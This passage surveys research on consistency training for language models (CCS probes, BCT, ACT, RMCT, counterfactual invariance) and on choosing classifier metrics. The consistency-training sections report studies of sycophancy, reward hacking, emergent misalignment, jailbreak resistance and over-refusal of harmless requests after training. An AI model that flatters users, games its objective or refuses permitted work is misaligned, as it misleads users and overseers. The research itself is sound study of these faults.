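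Other methods use a few unlabelled examples from the new environment. An older approach of this kind gives the features the same distribution in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues criticised this as the wrong invariance, because the distribution of a genuinely useful feature can change too. One country may have more cows than another, for example. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) notes that such matching often aligns backgrounds or colours instead of the objects, and some of the methods it tested did worse than ERM. Its own method is designed for a range of plausible new environments. It reports accuracy gains over ERM of 38.9% on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, but only 6.6% on coloured digits.

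## Language models trained to give consistent answers

In the cases so far, developers had labels and also wanted an invariance. Many questions people ask language models have no recorded answer, so some researchers use consistency in place of labels. A model that contradicts itself must be wrong at least once, and a program can detect the contradiction without having the right answer. But a consistency check cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently.

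### A probe for truth without labels

In 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They turned each question into two statements, one that answers it "yes" (x⁺) and one that answers it "no" (x⁻), and recorded the model's internal activity on both. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on that activity, then gives each statement a probability p of being true. The loss on a pair is

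[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when either probability is zero. A probe that gives 0.5 to every statement has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 1 to every statement has a loss of 2. The loss thus penalizes the constant answers that do well on a plain invariance score. Across ten datasets, CCS was about 4% more accurate on average than asking the models directly.

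Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that a probe can minimize this loss without tracking truth. If h is any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, a probe can set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the second is 0 because either h or 1 − h is zero. A probe that answers every question with h therefore has the lowest possible loss, and so does one that gets every answer backwards.

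The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which they added either an irrelevant word or the opinion of a character called Alice to each prompt. The probes they trained could end up detecting the word or Alice's opinion instead of the answer.

Later methods applied the same idea without a probe. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searched for a set of labels in which the model could easily predict each label from the others and no two labels contradicted each other. On three tasks, including checking solutions to maths problems, fine-tuning a model on these labels worked about as well as fine-tuning it on correct ones. But when the target was an arbitrary preference for poems about the sun, the method did no better than chance. Searching for coherent labels seems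 to recover whatever distinction is most prominent in the model. On some tasks that is the distinction between true and false answers, but a developer needs some labelled examples to check whether it is.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for much wider use of consistency objectives but recommend combining them with an ordinary loss on true answers or rewards to prevent trivial solutions.

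### Teaching a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training changes the language model itself. One of its main uses is to reduce sycophancy, in which a model shifts its answer towards a view the user has stated. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond to a prompt containing an added cue as they would to the same prompt without it. The developer has to specify the cue but not the right answer.

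The output version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues. The developer gives the model a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and saves its answer. The developer then adds a cue to the prompt, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A is wrong. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the model to give the saved answer to the altered prompt, using cross-entropy loss.

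The activation version (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, does not use answers. A language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer updates. ACT minimises the average of

‖h(altered prompt, current weights) − h(clean prompt, original weights)‖²,

where h is the residual stream. The average covers all layers and the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. Matching at every token position had made the models behave erratically.

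Irpan and colleagues first checked that matching activations could help. They copied the activations from the clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, while it processed the altered prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without copying. Copying activations at only one layer gave 65%.

They then trained five models on questions with wrong suggestions and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each cell in the table shows the share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, followed by its accuracy with no suggestion.

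| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 61.0% | 61.7% / 61.6% | 64.0% / 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 76.9% | 80.0% / 78.7% | 82.4% / 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 65.9% | 74.0% / 66.0% | 73.3% / 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 81.4% | 79.5% / 82.3% | 80.1% / 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 90.3% | 89.2% / 89.1% | 86.7% / 87.8% |

Resistance rose by 10 to 15 percentage points on the four Gemma models, mostly without a loss of accuracy. The gains were much smaller on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already fairly resistant. ACT raised Flash's resistance by less than a point and lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points.

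Irpan and colleagues used the same methods to make models refuse harmful requests hidden in misleading text. BCT increased resistance much more than ACT did, but it also made some models more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful. The researchers warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant information may learn to ignore too much.

### What the objective leaves out

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 four-option questions right. Users then add a hint to each question, and 90 of the hints are right. If the hints are equally reliable whether or not the model is right, the model and the hint are both right on 63 questions. Only the hint is right on 27, only the model on 7, and neither on 3. The table compares three ways of treating the hints.

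| Behaviour | Answers that stay the same | Correct answers with hints | Wrong hints resisted where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every hint | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Follow every hint | At most 66% | 90% | 0% |
| Follow only the right hints | 73% | 97% | 100% |

Consistency training pushes a model towards the behaviour in the first row. Its objective penalises the 27 corrections just as it does the 7 new mistakes, so a perfectly trained model stays at 70% accuracy however good the hints are. A sycophancy test that uses only wrong hints does not reveal this lost accuracy, because the first and third rows get the same score on it.

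If the hints were right only half the time, following them all would give 50% accuracy, and ignoring them would be better. Whether a hint is an irrelevant cue therefore depends on who gives it. It may be right to give a student's guess little weight but a specialist's opinion more weight than the model's own answer.

No model could reach the third row exactly, because it would have to recognise every wrong hint, but it could weigh each hint against its own confidence. If hints are right 90% of the time and their errors are spread evenly over the other three options, a hint multiplies the odds of the option it names by 0.9 / (0.1/3) = 27. If the model gave that option a 10% chance, the odds rise from 1:9 to 27:9, or 75%, and it should switch. If it gave the option a 1% chance, the hint raises this only to about 21%, and it should keep its answer.

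### Right and wrong cues lose influence together

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested whether consistency training teaches a model to weigh cues in this way. It compared BCT and ACT with two newer versions, AttCT and RMCT. AttCT comes from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) and matches the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. RMCT uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested letter about as often with the cue as without it.

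Gupta and colleagues applied all four methods to two small models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Each question followed a cue such as "I believe the answer is B". The cue was right for 239 questions (about 20%).

The first column below shows how often a wrong cue changed the model's answer to the suggested one, on test questions it answered correctly without a cue. The other two columns cover questions that the model got wrong without a cue both before and after training. On these, the researchers compared a cue naming the correct answer with one naming another wrong answer. Each cell gives the rate before and after training.

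| Model and method | Wrong cue followed, model right without it | Correct cue followed, model wrong without it | Wrong cue followed, model wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 49% → 12% | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
| Gemma, ACT | 49% → 24% | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 49% → 26% | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 49% → 9% | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 56% → 35% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
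| Llama, ACT | 56% → 24% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama, AttCT | 56% → 27% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Llama, RMCT | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

All four methods made the models follow wrong cues less, as their developers intended, but correct cues lost about as much influence. Before BCT, a correct cue fixed 62% of Gemma's wrong answers, and afterwards it fixed 6%.

Gupta and colleagues call a method selective if it makes a model follow wrong cues less often by at least 5 percentage points and reduces how often it follows correct cues by at most half as much. Over all cue positions, the drop for correct cues was 1.1 to 1.4 times the drop for wrong ones in seven combinations of method and model. The exception was BCT on Llama, where the ratio was 3.55 because the model followed wrong cues almost as often as before. The models followed correct cues more often to begin with, which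 inflates these ratios. When the drops are measured in proportion to the starting rates, the ratio for the same seven combinations was 0.84 to 1.06, still far above the limit of one half.

The models were barely selective before training either. On questions they got wrong, they followed correct cues only 2 to 10 points more often than wrong ones. This is to be expected, because the wording of a cue gives no evidence that it is right. Consistency training therefore reduced a general tendency to follow cues rather than destroying an ability to recognise good ones. This reduction is harmful only where cues are often right.

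The training data gave no reason to trust the cues, since they were right 20% of the time, which is no better than a random guess among four options. But more accurate cues would not have changed the objective, because BCT trains a model to give the same answer it gives without the cue. For 144 of the 239 correct cues, Gemma's answer without the cue was wrong, so BCT trained it to repeat those mistakes.

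Gupta and colleagues tried to fix BCT by changing its training targets. One variant adjusted the model's answer probabilities using the kind of calculation shown above, assuming that cues were right 80% of the time. Another used the correct labels to keep the model's right answers, replace its wrong answers where the cue was right, and drop the remaining questions. After ordinary BCT, Gemma followed correct cues 38 points less often and wrong cues 30 points less often. The drops were 28 and 19 points with the first variant, and 24 and 23 with the second. Both variants mostly weakened BCT's effect without making it selective for wrong cues.

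The second variant may have failed partly because of the mix of cues. Gemma's own answers were right for about 45% of the training questions, so the variant kept roughly 690 questions, of which about 450 had a wrong cue. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which the cues were right half the time and models were rewarded for correct answers. Those models kept their performance when the cue was right.

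The effect also depended on where the cue appeared. In training, the cue always came before the question, and in that position the methods removed 72% to 97% of wrong-cue following. When the cue came at the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than 10%, and BCT made Llama follow wrong cues more often than before. The largest reduction with the cue at the end was 62%, from RMCT on Llama. Training BCT with cues in four positions made it work for cues at the end of the prompt too, but on Llama it halved the effect for cues at the front.

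Gemma trained with RMCT also seemed to resist cues, but it had learned to answer D on 54% of questions without a cue. A model that favours D appears to resist every cue that names another letter. When the researchers corrected for this preference, RMCT removed only 10% of the model's tendency to follow wrong cues placed at the end of the prompt. With larger training steps, RMCT made Gemma give the same letter to nearly every question. This fully satisfies RMCT's objective, because the model then gives each letter as often with a cue as without one.

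Gupta and colleagues also examined a small group of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Earlier work had found that these heads carry cues to the answer. Resetting them to the values they take when the cue is absent corrected 60% to 91% of the cue-induced errors that remained after training, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. The cue therefore still influenced answers through these heads, and consistency training had only reduced its effect.

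The researchers recorded their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of 27 scored outcomes matched them. They correctly predicted that every method would make both models follow correct cues less often. They did not preregister the comparison of correct and wrong cues on the same questions. The models were also small and answered with only a letter, whereas BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason before answering. Gupta and colleagues cite one result from larger models. Tang and Khanna trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on a target equivalent to BCT's, and these models also agreed less often with users who suggested the correct answer.

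### When the model is already sycophantic

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied how consistency training affects models that already have a fault. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to produce 108 faulty models, each with one of four faults. One fault was sycophancy, which they produced using problems about greatest common divisors in which the user proposes an answer. In the fine-tuning examples, the user was always right and the model agreed. In the test, the user was wrong, claiming for instance that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14 (it is 7). During fine-tuning, agreeing with the user was a perfect proxy for being right, much as colour was a good proxy for the label in the coloured digits.

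They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT. In most of the others, the model generates its own training answers. One method samples three answers and keeps the one the model gives the highest average probability. Another asks the model to revise its first draft.

All seven methods made sycophancy worse more often than they reduced it, with reductions in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Results for other faults were better. Two methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, in 80% of runs. Two methods reduced emergent misalignment, a broad tendency to give harmful answers after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task, in about three-quarters of runs. These figures show how often each fault decreased, not by how much.

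Africa and Mani prove that if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show a fault such as sycophancy, sampling several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one makes the fault more common, and taking more samples increases the effect. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are sycophantic and always outscore honest ones. The highest-scoring of three answers is then sycophantic unless all three are honest, so the rate rises to 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%. If honest answers always outscore sycophantic ones, the rate falls to 0.6³ = 21.6%.

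In Africa and Mani's experiments, fine-tuning a model on its own answers, without any selection, accounted for much of the improvement on the less stable faults. Selecting and revising answers contributed to the rise in sycophancy. They suggest that consistency training strengthens faults that stay the same when the prompt changes and weakens those that do not.

This need not contradict the gains that Irpan and colleagues reported, since they started from ordinary models. They also warn that the method assumes good behaviour on clean prompts and could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. In their experiments on harmful requests, they kept only prompts on which the model already behaved safely. However, this assumption about clean prompts does not fully explain the difference. Africa and Mani's clean prompts for BCT and ACT only asked for the greatest common divisor and contained no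 claim for the model to agree with, yet according to Gupta and colleagues, the rise in sycophancy was significant for ACT.

### Enforcing invariance only where a difference is irrelevant

Before training, a developer could instead decide which differences between prompts should affect the answer, and require consistency only across the others. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this for race and gender in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender mentioned, and labelled each pair under a policy they developed with domain experts. A pair is "invariant" if both prompts should get the same response, "dependent" if the response needs the demographic information, and "agnostic" if the responses can be the same or different. For example, a man and a woman should get the same advice if they ask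 how to contest a parking fine, but different advice if they ask which cancer screenings they need.

Demir and colleagues require consistency only on invariant pairs. They do not require identical wording, since names and pronouns can differ harmlessly. Their method compares scores from a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to rate responses. But this reward model was itself biased, giving the same response a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white or male person.

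Their best method cancels such shifts by scoring both sets of responses under the same prompt. Suppose responses to the female version of a prompt average 7 and responses to the male version average 5, only because the reward model adds 2 points to anything written for the female version. Comparing 7 with 5 would wrongly suggest a difference in quality. When the method swaps the demographic words in the male responses and scores them under the female prompt, they also average 7, and the gap disappears. The loss is half the sum of the squared gaps under the two prompts, so it is zero here.

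The starting model in the experiments, trained on text without demographic information, was nearly invariant but unhelpful. Reinforcement learning on the reward model alone made it more helpful but increased the differences in how it treated the groups. Adding the matched scores preserved most of the gain in helpfulness and slowed the growth of those differences. None of the four methods Demir and colleagues tested restored the starting model's invariance.

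One of the four methods did match the wording, by making the model's next-token probabilities similar for the two prompts. Training with this method led to good scores on multiple-choice tests but much worse ones on open-ended responses, which often included irrelevant remarks about race or gender. A developer who used only the multiple-choice tests would have missed this problem. Three other language models judged the open-ended responses, so that evaluation also relies on a proxy.

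When the training data also included the other kinds of pair, applying the objective only to the invariant pairs preserved the quality of responses that needed the demographic information. The method therefore avoids much of the excess invariance caused by treating every difference as irrelevant. It relies on people to judge which differences are relevant, and Demir and colleagues acknowledge that some of those judgements are contestable.

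The same approach would be harder to apply to hints. A reader can tell from a question about a parking fine whether gender matters to it, but whether a user's suggested answer deserves weight depends on how reliable the user is, which the prompt may not show.

### The case for consistency objectives

Pres and colleagues argue that training on one answer at a time misses a class of failures. A sycophantic answer can look reasonable by itself, and the fault shows only in comparison with the answer the model gives to a user with a different view. They propose scoring groups of answers, with 0 for a consistent group and −1 for an inconsistent one. The developer adds the average of these scores, multiplied by a weight, to the ordinary training objective.

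Under their proposal, a developer can require answers to change as well as to stay the same. For instance, a model that calls one statement true can be required to call a contradictory statement false. Such a rule penalises a model for keeping its answer when the meaning changes, as text classifiers did when words were swapped for their antonyms. But CCS already included a rule of this kind, and arbitrary features still satisfied it, so the loss on true answers that Pres and colleagues recommend remains necessary.

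Irpan and colleagues give a more practical reason for consistency training. Companies often reuse example responses that people or older models wrote. These go out of date when the company changes its guidelines, and training on them can give a new model the weaknesses of an old one. Consistency training avoids both problems by using fresh responses from the model being trained. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to be less sycophantic using answers from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, its accuracy on MMLU fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they used its own answers instead, its accuracy was 89.1%. The advantage was less clear in the experiments on harmful requests, where the old responses came from the previous generation of models and sometimes worked better.

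The data also take little work to produce, since nobody has to write a response for each prompt. Developers still have to choose the clean prompts, design the cues and filter out prompts on which the model behaves badly. Some versions also need a lot of computing. RMCT, for example, samples 256 answers per question.

Some models produce increasingly distressed-sounding replies when a user repeatedly rejects their answers. Gautam and colleagues report that BCT reduced these replies almost to zero in the model they tested, while the three versions of consistency training that match a model's internal activity, including ACT and AttCT, made them more common than before training. They also found that training against harmful requests with BCT reduced sycophancy, although the training data contained no examples of sycophancy.

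## Choosing a metric for a classifier

In several of the earlier cases, one metric hid a fault that another would have revealed. Accuracy, for example, hid a fault in the text classifiers trained on synonyms. No metric suits every classifier, because metrics weight mistakes differently and the right weights depend on how people use the answers. A developer can therefore start with the decision the classifier will support and the harm each kind of mistake would do.

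### From a decision to a threshold

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have, a prevalence of 1%. The classifier flags 90% of the people with the disease (its sensitivity, or recall) and clears 95% of those without it (its specificity). A confusion matrix is a table of the resulting counts.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 true positives (TP) | 495 false positives (FP), or false alarms |
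| Cleared | 10 false negatives (FN), or misses | 9,405 true negatives (TN) |

The classifier labels 9,495 people correctly, an accuracy of 94.95%. A program that clears everyone labels 9,900 correctly, or 99%, so the useless program scores higher on accuracy.

Whether the clinic should use the classifier depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let c_FN be the loss from a miss and c_FP the loss from a false alarm. Clearing everyone gives a total loss of 100 × c_FN, and using the classifier gives 10 × c_FN + 495 × c_FP. The classifier's loss is lower if 90 × c_FN is greater than 495 × c_FP, which is true when a miss is more than 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Flagging everyone gives a loss of 9,900 × c_FP, which is lower than the classifier's only if a miss is more than 940.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

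Many classifiers give a probability instead of a yes or no, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the clinic acts. If a person has the disease with probability p, flagging them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP and clearing them has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when p exceeds

c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss costs as much as nine false alarms, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 10%.

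In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) apply this reasoning to ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between an extensive operation and a conservative one. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, they accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians in different countries gave thresholds from 5% (up to 19 unnecessary operations) to 40% (up to 1.5). A developer can work with such a range, since a classifier whose errors do the least overall harm at every threshold in it is the right choice whatever the exact trade-off.

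### What each metric measures

The table gives the formulas for the common metrics, where n is the number of cases, p is a stated probability, y is the outcome (1 or 0) and t is the threshold.

| Metric | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / n | What share of all answers is right? |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | What share of the people flagged have the disease? |
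| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | What share of the people with the disease are flagged? |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Are precision and recall both high? (It is their harmonic mean.) |
| Matthews coefficient | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | How strongly do the answers correlate with the truth? |
| Area under the ROC curve | Probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one | How well does the classifier rank cases? |
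| Area under the precision-recall curve | Average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1 | How free of false alarms is the list, especially near the top? |
| Expected calibration error | Average gap between mean p and the observed frequency, over groups of cases with similar p | Do stated probabilities match what happens? |
| Brier score | Average of (p − y)² | How close are the probabilities to the outcomes? |
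| Net benefit | TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t) | How much good does acting on the classifier do, at stated costs? |

Precision and recall mislead most easily when only one is reported. Flagging everyone gives a recall of 100%, and flagging only the most obvious case may give a precision of 100%. The clinic's classifier has a recall of 90% but a precision of 90/585 = 15.4%, so about five of every six people it flags are healthy.

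The other yes-or-no metrics can rank the same two classifiers differently. Suppose a second classifier finds only 50 of the 100 people with the disease but raises only 50 false alarms. The last two rows of the table give the total harm from errors, with one false alarm as the unit.

| | Clear everyone | First classifier | Cautious classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 94.95% | 99% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 92.5% | 74.7% |
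| Precision | Undefined | 15.4% | 50% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Matthews coefficient | Undefined | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Cost if a miss equals 5 false alarms | 500 | 545 | 300 |
| Cost if a miss equals 20 false alarms | 2,000 | 695 | 1,050 |

Accuracy, F1 and the Matthews coefficient are all higher for the cautious classifier than for the first one, but the cautious classifier is the better choice only if a miss does less harm than about 11 false alarms.

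Each of these metrics gives a relative weight to misses and false alarms. Accuracy weights them equally. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. With 200 people who have the disease and 19,800 who don't, each miss lowers sensitivity by 1/200 and each false alarm lowers specificity by 1/19,800, so balanced accuracy gives a miss 99 times the weight of a false alarm. That ratio comes from the prevalence of the disease, not from how harmful it is.

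The weight F1 gives a miss relative to a false alarm depends on the classifier's own F1 score. Flagging one more person, who has the disease with probability p, adds 2p on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to its denominator, so F1 rises if p is greater than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.50, the threshold is 25%, and a miss counts as much as three false alarms. At 0.26, the threshold is 13%, and a miss counts as much as between six and seven. Tuning a classifier for F1 therefore gives misses less relative weight as the classifier improves, although the disease is as dangerous as before.

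F1 also leaves out the true negatives, so it changes when the developer swaps the positive and negative classes. If "healthy" counts as the positive class, the first classifier's F1 rises from 0.26 to 0.97. The Matthews coefficient stays the same after this swap, but it depends on prevalence. At a prevalence of 50%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a coefficient of 0.85 instead of 0.36. A developer who compared these values from two hospitals might conclude that the classifier worked much better in one of them when only the prevalence differed.

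### The dispute over rare classes

The areas under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve and the precision-recall curve summarise performance at all thresholds. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, which is the share of healthy people the classifier flags. A classifier that ranks people at random has an ROC area of 0.5 and a precision-recall area about equal to the prevalence, which is 0.01 in the clinic.

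Both areas depend only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave the areas unchanged, even though no woman would then reach the 10% threshold for extensive surgery.

Researchers often recommend the precision-recall area when one class is rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a low false positive rate can still mean many false alarms when healthy people are numerous. The clinic's rate is only 5%, but it produces 495 false alarms for 90 true positives. *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) gives a less sound version of this argument. It advises against the ROC curve for imbalanced data because a classifier making every possible false positive would still look good. That cannot be right as written, because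 such a classifier would have no true negatives and so a false positive rate of 100%.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general recommendation. They show that

ROC area = 1 − E[FPR(t)]
precision-recall area = 1 − P(negative) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)],

where FPR(t) is the false positive rate at threshold t, and E is the average over the scores that the classifier gives to positive cases. The second formula divides by the share of all cases that score above t. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so false alarms there count for more.

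Suppose a classifier ranks 20 people, and the two who have the disease come 2nd and 10th. The ROC area is 27/36 = 0.75. The precision-recall area, calculated as the mean precision at each positive case, is (1/2 + 2/10)/2 = 0.35. Moving the positive case in 2nd place up to 1st raises the precision-recall area to 0.60, but moving the one in 10th place up to 9th raises it only to 0.36. Either change raises the ROC area to 0.78.

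McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice of metric depends on where in the ranking mistakes matter most, and that the rarity of the positive class does not settle it. They recommend the area under the precision-recall curve when false alarms are the worse mistake, as when chemists pick a few molecules for expensive trials. They recommend the area under the ROC curve when misses are worse or when nobody yet knows how people will use the classifier.

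They also argue that the precision-recall area can favour groups in which the condition is more common, because more of the high scores belong to those groups. In a simulation with prevalences of 5% and 1%, they repeatedly chose the best of 15 random reorderings of the scores. Choosing by the precision-recall area improved the ranking within the first group and worsened it within the second, while choosing by the ROC area improved both. The evidence from four real datasets is weaker, since the bias grew as the groups' prevalences diverged but results were mixed where the prevalences were similar. Their theorem on this bias assumes that scores are perfectly calibrated in the lower-prevalence group and that its prevalence approaches zero, so it doesn't settle what happens in ordinary data.

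McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers, partly with a language model, and found 424 that claimed the area under the precision-recall curve is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

Later authors still disagree. Van Calster and colleagues agree with McDermott and colleagues and see no grounds for calling the ROC area misleading. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues still consider the precision-recall curve more informative for rare classes. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a heart condition present in about one in 472 cases, selects models by average precision because a screening tool acts on the highest-ranked cases. It also reports the ROC area and warns that average precision can't be compared between datasets with different prevalences.

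The arithmetic about false alarms is correct, and it is a reason to report precision at the threshold the clinic will use. It does not show that averaging precision over every threshold ranks classifiers better, because all the classifiers are tested on the same data, with the same prevalence. The heart study's reason is better because it concerns how people will use the output. But a clinic that can follow up only 100 people could count the true positives among the 100 highest scores, which matches its decision more closely than the area under either curve does.

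### Probabilities and net benefit

A clinic that sets its decision threshold by weighing the harm of false positives against that of false negatives needs accurate probabilities, and calibration error measures how far they are off. It is not enough on its own, because if 1% of patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a 1% risk has a calibration error of zero but cannot distinguish those who have the disease from those who do not. The result also depends on how the developer groups the cases, and overestimates can cancel underestimates within a group. Van Calster and colleagues therefore prefer a plot of predicted probabilities against observed frequencies. In their data on 894 women, 434 had malignant tumours, 23% more than the ADNEX model predicted.

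The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor separation of the classes, but it is hard to interpret when a condition is rare. If 1% of people have the condition, a model that gives everyone a 1% risk scores 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, which looks excellent because a perfect score is zero. (Van Calster and colleagues give 0.09 for this case, which is the value at a prevalence of 10%.) A scaled version, 1 minus the ratio of a model's score to the score of this uninformative model, gives the uninformative model zero.

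The scaled Brier score can still mislead a clinic that uses a specific threshold. The Brier score is equivalent to averaging the loss from decisions evenly over all thresholds from 0% to 100%. For ADNEX, 65% of those thresholds fall outside the 5% to 40% range that clinicians consider reasonable, so a model could improve its score without improving any decision they would make.

Net benefit uses only the relevant threshold. At 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 with benign ones, which gives

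414/894 − (164/894) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.44.

Giving every woman the extensive operation has a net benefit of 0.43, so ADNEX's advantage is much smaller than one might expect from its ROC area of 0.91, though still worth having. ADNEX avoided 296 unnecessary operations and missed 20 cancers. If each missed cancer counts as nine unnecessary operations, the net gain is 296 − 180 = 116, or about 13 fewer unnecessary operations per 100 women.

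Net benefit misleads when the assumed costs are wrong. At a threshold of 10%, the clinic's cautious classifier has a net benefit of 44 true positives per 10,000 people, and the first classifier has 35. At 5%, the ranking reverses, with 47 for the cautious classifier and 64 for the first. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a decision curve, which plots net benefit over the range of reasonable thresholds. For these classifiers, the two lines would cross at about 8%.

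A metric calculated from past records also cannot show how using the model will change treatment. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues found that prediction models can harm patients even if they separate the classes well and remain calibrated after deployment. For example, if doctors withhold treatment from patients who are predicted to do badly, those patients may do badly because they were not treated, and the prediction will appear correct. The researchers want evaluations to measure the model's effect on treatment decisions and patients' outcomes.

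### The training loss and the reported metric

The metric a developer reports need not be the number that training minimises. For training, the usual choice is a proper loss, one whose expected value is best when the model states the true probabilities. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of disease. If the loss is the absolute error, stating 10% has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, but stating zero has an expected loss of only 0.1. Absolute error therefore rewards the wrong probability. With log loss (the logistic loss or cross-entropy described earlier), the expected loss is

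−0.1 × ln p − 0.9 × ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.1. Stating 10% gives 0.33 and stating 1% gives 0.47. The Brier score is also proper.

Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 performance measures on two conditions. A measure had to be proper, and it had to either keep statistical performance separate from the consequences of decisions or account for those consequences correctly. Seventeen measures met both conditions, and only F1 met neither. Accuracy is proper only at a threshold of 50%, and balanced accuracy only at a threshold equal to the prevalence.

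When the researchers recalibrated ADNEX to correct its underestimated risks, all the strictly proper measures improved, but nearly all the summary measures of yes-or-no performance, such as accuracy and F1, became markedly worse. A developer who relied on accuracy would have rejected the correction. The summary measures probably worsened because the higher estimates moved more women above the 10% threshold, which caught more cancers but added false alarms. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, while a 10% threshold implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

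A developer can train with log loss and then apply the threshold c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), where c_FP and c_FN are the costs of a false positive and a false negative. This usually works better than training directly for accuracy or F1. Those metrics change only when a case crosses the threshold, so most small adjustments to the model leave them unchanged and don't indicate how to improve it. Log loss changes with the predicted probability of every case. If the costs change, or two hospitals disagree about them, the same model can be used with different thresholds.

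The method depends on accurate probabilities. When a miss counted as much as nine false alarms, the best threshold for ADNEX was 6% instead of 10%, presumably because the model's risk estimates were too low. Developers can cause a larger error by training on an artificial dataset with equal numbers of sick and healthy people. In a clinic where 1% of people are sick, a predicted probability of 50% then corresponds to a true probability of only 1%, so the developer has to convert the probabilities before applying the threshold. A very simple model may be unable to get all the probabilities right. Giving more weight in training to cases near the threshold might then produce better decisions than plain log loss.

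Even if the reported metric is a proper score, it may not be the best one to train on. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) studies assessors, which are models that predict how well another model will do on a given example. A hospital could use one to decide which cases a doctor should handle instead of a classifier. The paper compares the obvious approach, training the assessor to predict the score of interest, with training it to predict a different score and converting its predictions with a formula.

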